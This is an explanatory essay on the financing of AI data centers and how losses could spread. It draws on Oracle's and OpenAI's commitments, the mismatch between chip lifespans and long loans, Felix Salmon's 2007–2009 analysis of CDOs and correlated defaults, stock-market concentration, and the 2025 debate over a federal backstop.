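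Oracle's finances show how the sums have grown. By 2026 it had more than $160 billion of liabilities, $133 billion of them tied to AI, and less than $40 billion in cash, according to an article on Blizine. Customers had signed contracts to pay it $553 billion, more than half of it from OpenAI. These figures aren't a direct update of the Financial Times count, because Oracle also borrows to serve other customers.

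A lender to one of these projects may rely on another company for payment rather than directly on OpenAI. In New Mexico, for example, the tenant is Oracle, which would still owe rent if its own customers stopped paying. This protects the lender, but the protection is weaker than Meta's, because a collapse in demand for AI would deprive Oracle of much of its expected income just when its landlords and lenders needed it to pay.

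### Short-lived chips and long loans

Even with a reliable tenant, a data center may become outdated before its debt is repaid. "Data center deals are 20 to 30 year tenor fundings," Ruth Yang of S&P said in Fortune (2025), and nobody knows what the technology will look like in five years. Lenders have no history they can use to estimate the later payments.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, including $5.5 billion for chips, and the owner borrows the full amount for 20 years at 7% interest. Equal yearly payments would be about $944 million. Most of the early payments go toward interest, so after five years the owner still owes $8.6 billion. If the chips are worthless by then and everything else has kept its value, the loan is backed by only $4.5 billion of property. The owner also needs billions more for new chips if it wants to keep its customers.

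Even five years may be too generous. The American Prospect, citing a paper from the Center for Public Enterprise, said that chips running AI models around the clock may last no more than two years. But a chip still has value after a better one appears. If computing power is scarce, customers will rent older chips for less demanding work.

Lenders can avoid much of this mismatch by requiring borrowers to repay chip loans within a few years. Alternatively, the landlord can take out a long loan for only the building, power and cooling, which last longer than chips, while the tenant buys its own chips, as Meta does at Hyperion. Repaying that loan still depends on someone wanting a data center in that place for decades, and an empty one is hard to convert to another use.

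### Is this ordinary project finance?

Companies have long used separate entities to pay for pipelines, power stations and office buildings. Gene Marks, who began working in accounting in the 1980s, recalled that his biggest client then was Centocor, a biotechnology company with minority stakes in partnerships that borrowed to develop its drugs. Some of the drugs failed, he wrote, without causing a stock market panic.

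The argument is a good one for the strongest tenants. They disclose their lease commitments, so investors can add these to the reported debt, as Moody's has done. Moody's said in July 2026 that "credit metrics are still very strong for most of these companies." Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since late 2024, while their yearly earnings have risen by $323 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). But those earnings exclude depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, which is one of the main costs of owning chips.

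The difference in size makes the comparison with biotechnology less reassuring. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into those drug partnerships over a decade or so, whereas Hyperion alone raised $27 billion. A power station also tends to have customers with predictable electricity needs, but nobody knows how much computing OpenAI will need in the 2040s.

A tenant's disclosures also cover only its own side of the deal. Many private credit funds report which software companies they have lent to, but the financing of AI infrastructure is much harder to observe, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. An investor can look up how much rent Meta has promised and still not know which funds, insurers and pension savers would lose money if a weaker tenant stopped paying.

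## How losses could spread through the financial system

Salmon ran into a similar gap in investors' knowledge in June 2007, when he was blogging for Portfolio. Two hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns were in trouble after buying *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds or loans and sells claims, called tranches, on the income from them. Holders of the safest tranches get paid first, and holders of the riskiest take the first losses. Many CDOs contained debt backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, and some contained pieces of other CDOs.

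### Salmon on the 2008 crisis

That month Salmon, in *Unpacking the Risks in the CDO Market*, set out four risks:

1. Subprime borrowers could stop paying.
2. Their defaults could cause losses on CDOs. It was hard to say how large, because investors could not easily see what each CDO contained.
3. Investors who had to sell could get a poor price even for a sound tranche. Traders were talking of top-rated tranches yielding 2.7 percentage points more than US government bonds, although Salmon thought these tranches were very unlikely to default.
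4. If many investors sold, or lost their appetite for new CDOs, credit could dry up.

A lack of credit would make it harder for subprime borrowers to refinance, so more of them would default. Salmon called this "a nice little circle" but thought the links were "far from clear." For example, the circle would break if investors stayed calm and held on to their CDOs. He thought the situation justified concern but not panic.

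Credit markets seized up that August, and Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Salmon had described the mechanism well but underestimated how likely it was to happen. In a follow-up post, *Blogging Risks in the CDO Market*, he considered a claim that some CDOs made up entirely of low-rated subprime debt had investment-grade ratings on 95% of their value. He doubted that the rating agencies were "that stupid." Such CDOs did exist, and the agencies later downgraded a great many of them.

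He also wrote in that post that systemic shocks usually come from somewhere unexpected, so something obscure might be more dangerous than subprime mortgages, which everybody was already writing about. People have been writing about an AI bubble since at least 2025, but judging by 2008, this attention offers little protection.

Salmon's February 2009 Wired cover story, "Recipe for Disaster," gave a fuller explanation of what had gone wrong. It was about the Gaussian copula, a formula that the mathematician David X. Li applied to credit in a 2000 paper. The formula calculates the chance that loans will default together from each loan's chance of default and a measure of how closely the loans are connected. The Columbia Journalism Review praised the article for making the formula clear to readers without much mathematics. Lenders and bond investors badly wanted a way to measure correlation,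 and the formula let the market in mortgage securities grow enormously.

Li had estimated correlation from the prices of *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, instead of from a long record of actual defaults. Salmon objected that those prices came from years when house prices were rising and few borrowers got into trouble at once. When house prices fell across the whole country, defaults that had looked separate happened at the same time.

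In July 2012, after scandals at JPMorgan, Barclays and HSBC, Salmon argued that better regulation could not fix finance. According to *Can Financial Regulation Be Fixed?* (Kwak, 2012), he wanted a market in which a bank that mistreated its customers would lose them. That would require breaking the largest firms "into many small pieces." His argument was mainly about dishonest conduct, so it has little bearing on honest loans that go bad. It does apply to markets where customers have few other companies to turn to, such as the market for AI chips.

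### Two loans and one tenant

Salmon does not seem to have applied the Wired argument to data center debt, but it applies there too. Suppose a lender makes two loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both borrowers default is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If both borrowers depend on rent from the same tenant, and would default if, and only if, that tenant stopped paying, the chance that both default is 5%.

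Most real cases lie in between. If two loans each have a chance *p* of default, and their defaults have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both default is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation | Both default | Exactly one defaults | Neither defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 91.2% |
| 1 (one tenant decides both) | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the risk that both loans fail is twenty times higher in the bottom row than in the top one. This affects anyone who thought that two defaults at once were almost impossible, such as the holder of a safe tranche that loses money only if both loans fail.

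A bank could have lent on data centers in New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin and thought it had spread its risk, even though OpenAI's payments support all three. In 2007 Salmon guessed that the people assembling CDOs had made a similar case to the rating agencies, that mortgages from all over the country wouldn't all go bad at once. But the 5% figure is an upper limit, because Oracle stands between OpenAI and the New Mexico lenders, and a landlord may be able to find another tenant.

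### AI's weight in the stock market

Share prices connect companies that have never lent to one another. Salmon and his co-hosts have discussed AI's effect on share prices several times. In "Schrödinger's Equities," released on January 3, 2026, they talked about why US shares ended 2025 on a high but did worse than shares abroad, and what part AI played, according to Slate. Three months later they tried to make sense of what Slate's description of *Spice World* (2026) calls the "astronomical valuations" of OpenAI and SpaceX. That phrase is the closest Slate's descriptions come to a judgment, and a producer may have written it.

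An S&P 500 index fund owns about 500 companies, but much of its money is in a few of them. Axios' *Stock market is more concentrated than ever, raising risks* (2024) measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. If all 500 companies were the same size, the total would be 20. It was 123 at the peak of the dot-com boom in March 2000 and 207 in December 2024. A fund with a total of 207 is about as diversified as one that owns equal amounts of 48 stocks.

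Seven of the largest companies also accounted for roughly 75% of the S&P 500's rise between October 2022 and November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The US market has been more concentrated in one industry before. Paul Marsh of London Business School told Fortune (2026) that railroads made up 63% of the market in 1900, whereas technology made up 37% at the end of 2024.

In summer 2026 the index was calm even though individual stocks were volatile, because gains in some stocks largely offset losses in others. Axios' *How AI explains recent stock market weirdness* (2026) reported that a measure of individual stocks' volatility rose above 50 in July, compared with an average of about 32 over the previous decade.

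That calm depends on the stocks not moving together, just as the safety of a CDO tranche depended on the underlying debts not defaulting together. If an index holds many equally large stocks, each with a volatility of 50, and the correlation between them is 0.1, the index has a volatility of about 16. If the correlation rises to 0.6, the index's volatility rises to about 39, even though no single stock has become riskier. A general loss of faith in AI could raise the correlation that much.

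Households would bear some of the losses. Advisor Perspectives' *We're All AI Investors Now, and That's Risky* (2026) notes that the US has become a nation of stock investors over the past 40 years, so most people with retirement savings are invested in AI whether they meant to be or not. Economists often estimate that people cut their yearly spending by a few cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a lasting loss of $2.5 trillion would reduce spending by $75 billion a year. That would hurt, but it would not by itself cause banks to fail.

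### From OpenAI to its lenders' lenders

Losses could also spread through debts and contracts. One possible chain starts with OpenAI, because so many other companies' plans depend on it.

| Step | On record | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs short of money | Its adjusted operating loss is larger than its revenue | Whether investors would stop covering the loss |
| Its suppliers lose income | It accounts for more than half of Oracle's contracted sales | How much it would cut, and how quickly |
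| Their lenders lose money | Banks and funds have lent against sites built for OpenAI | What an empty data center would sell for |
| Insurers and savers lose money | Insurers and funds provide private credit | Which of them hold this debt, and how much |
| Share prices fall and credit tightens | AI companies dominate the stock market | Whether falling prices would force investors to sell |

OpenAI is not about to run out of money. The $122 billion it raised in spring 2026 would cover eleven quarters of losses at the third-quarter rate if investors pay all of it in cash and the losses stop growing. However, the losses will probably keep growing. Even if OpenAI failed, the damage might be limited. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit*, hosts Sebastian Mallaby and Rebecca Patterson discussed the idea that there is an OpenAI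 bubble rather than a broad AI bubble. If so, OpenAI's customers would move to rivals such as Anthropic, which would need computing power and might rent the same data centers.

The chain is more dangerous if demand for AI falls everywhere. Oracle would then owe rent on data centers it could not fill. CoreWeave could get into trouble sooner, because in late 2025 nearly a third of its debt was due within a year. Even if its customers pay on time, it has to keep finding new lenders. This is the fourth risk Salmon described in 2007.

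The loans could also lose value before anyone missed a payment. A bank that can wait may be little affected, but a fund that has borrowed to buy loans may have to sell. For example, a fund might have $100 million of data center loans, $40 million of it bought with borrowed money, and a lender that won't let its debt exceed 40% of its assets. If the loans fall in value by 20%, the fund has $80 million of assets and still owes $40 million. It has to sell about $13 million of loans to repay enough debt to get back to the limit, at a time when other funds may be selling too. Nobody outside the industry knows how many funds are in this position.

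Lenders have already lost money because investors feared that AI would succeed. In early 2026 investors worried that it would replace a lot of business software, and more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies fell to distressed prices in four weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. A fund that lends to both software companies and data centers therefore has a partial hedge, because its software loans lose value if AI succeeds and its data center loans lose value if AI fails. The hedge would not help much in a panic, when investors tend to sell whatever they can.

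A fall in OpenAI's valuation could affect share prices more quickly through accounting rules. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in private AI companies and must record changes in the value of those stakes as profits or losses. In the first quarter of 2026, the three reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their ordinary operations, mostly gains of this kind. That income raised S&P 500 earnings by about 12%. If OpenAI or Anthropic had to raise money at a lower valuation, some of those gains would become losses, and the three companies' reported profits would fall even if they had not lost any customers.

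### Official warnings and the case against them

The Bank of England's concern has moved from shares to debt. In 2025 it warned of a possible global market correction because AI companies might be overvalued, according to the encyclopedia article *AI bubble*. OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled in a year, from $157 billion to $500 billion. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which it thought made stress more likely to spread, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank still thought share prices looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls.

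Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the Dutch bank ING, disagrees. In DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), he said he saw no "systemic industry-wide risk" in the links between AI companies. He pointed to the financial strength of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet and to what he considered real demand. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, mostly agreed but worried about interest rates. AI companies expect most of their profits years from now, and higher rates make distant profits worth less today.

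Slijkerman is persuasive about the four companies he named. Fortune also noted in January that today's AI giants have less debt relative to earnings than WorldCom, the telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002. But a chain of losses would probably start with companies like Oracle and CoreWeave, which are much weaker than Nvidia or Microsoft.

Two writers disagree about whether AI debt resembles subprime mortgages. Ed Zitron, who was among the first to call AI a bubble, according to the Carnegie Endowment, wrote "The Subprime Data Center Crisis." *No Ed Zitron, AI bond issuance is not AI’s "Subprime Mortgage Crisis"* (July 2026) replies that the comparison fails even if developers abandon finished data centers. Zitron planned to respond that much of the spending could come from outside the "big four."

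The totals support the reply. By a common estimate, Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages in early 2007. Companies issued $825 billion of AI-related debt in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026, most of it rated investment grade. Only about $96 billion of debt depended on OpenAI in November 2025. That figure has probably grown a lot since, and faster growth would strengthen Zitron's case.

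The 2008 crisis was so bad because of both the size of the losses and the way banks had funded their mortgage securities. They had bought them with short-term borrowed money, so modest losses were enough to frighten their lenders. The dot-com crash destroyed a lot of wealth without causing a banking crisis, largely because shareholders took most of the losses. An AI crash would probably fall somewhere between the two, and would be closer to 2008 the more the holders of data center debt have borrowed.

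### Signs of stress in the markets

If investors expected a chain of defaults, they would pay more to insure the weaker borrowers' debt. The price for Oracle's debt is the most useful one to watch. In late 2025, five-year insurance on it cost as much as 1.25% of the amount insured per year, or $125,000 a year for $10 million of debt, according to ICE Data Services, after reaching a three-year high in November. If lenders recovered 40% of what they were owed after a default, that price would imply a default risk of about 2% a year, or 10% over five years.

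The real risk was probably lower than the price of this insurance implied, because sellers want a profit and some buyers may have been banks protecting themselves against large loans to Oracle's projects. But these prices can also understate risk, as Salmon's Wired article shows. Li's formula relied on them too, and they were low until the crisis began.

The stock market showed several warning signs in 2026. In June, the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix announced plans to slow its AI business, and shares fell around the world. James Reilly of Capital Economics told clients that the volatility was "evidence of excessive froth," Fortune (2026) reported. His firm noted that similar selloffs had previously happened only in bear markets, such as those of the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis.

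Markets lost $2.5 trillion on November 5, according to *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* (Marcus, 2026). *Stock market 'corrects' as AI bubble* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen from a high of 54,349 to 48,147 by November 20. That 11% drop is large enough to count as a correction.

These falls were only a modest test of the chain, because a correction of 11% is small next to the dot-com crash and OpenAI was still paying its bills. They show that bad news about AI can quickly cost shareholders a lot, but there is less sign that the losses have reached lenders. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by late October, and the distressed loans of early 2026 came from a fear that AI would work too well.

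### A federal backstop?

The US government could stop such a chain by paying the lenders. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested something like this at a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025. When asked how OpenAI would finance its chips and data centers, she mentioned banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee," according to the essay *The AI Bubble*. She confirmed to the interviewer that she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

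OpenAI withdrew the idea within a day. Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word had "muddied the point," and chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had several leading AI companies, so if one failed, others would take its place.

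Friar had explained that a government guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI's projects take on more debt. On a $10 billion loan, cutting the interest rate from 7% to 5% would save $200 million in the first year. Lenders would accept the lower rate because taxpayers would bear the risk, but lenders would also have less reason to check whether the data center could cover its costs. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio now helps OpenAI in a similar way, with Nvidia's shareholders bearing the risk.

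Sacks's refusal may not bind anyone in a crisis. If only OpenAI were in trouble, a government could probably let it fail, for the reason he gave. Standing aside would be harder if insurers and pension funds were failing too. In September 2008, US authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and the next day they rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on CDOs.
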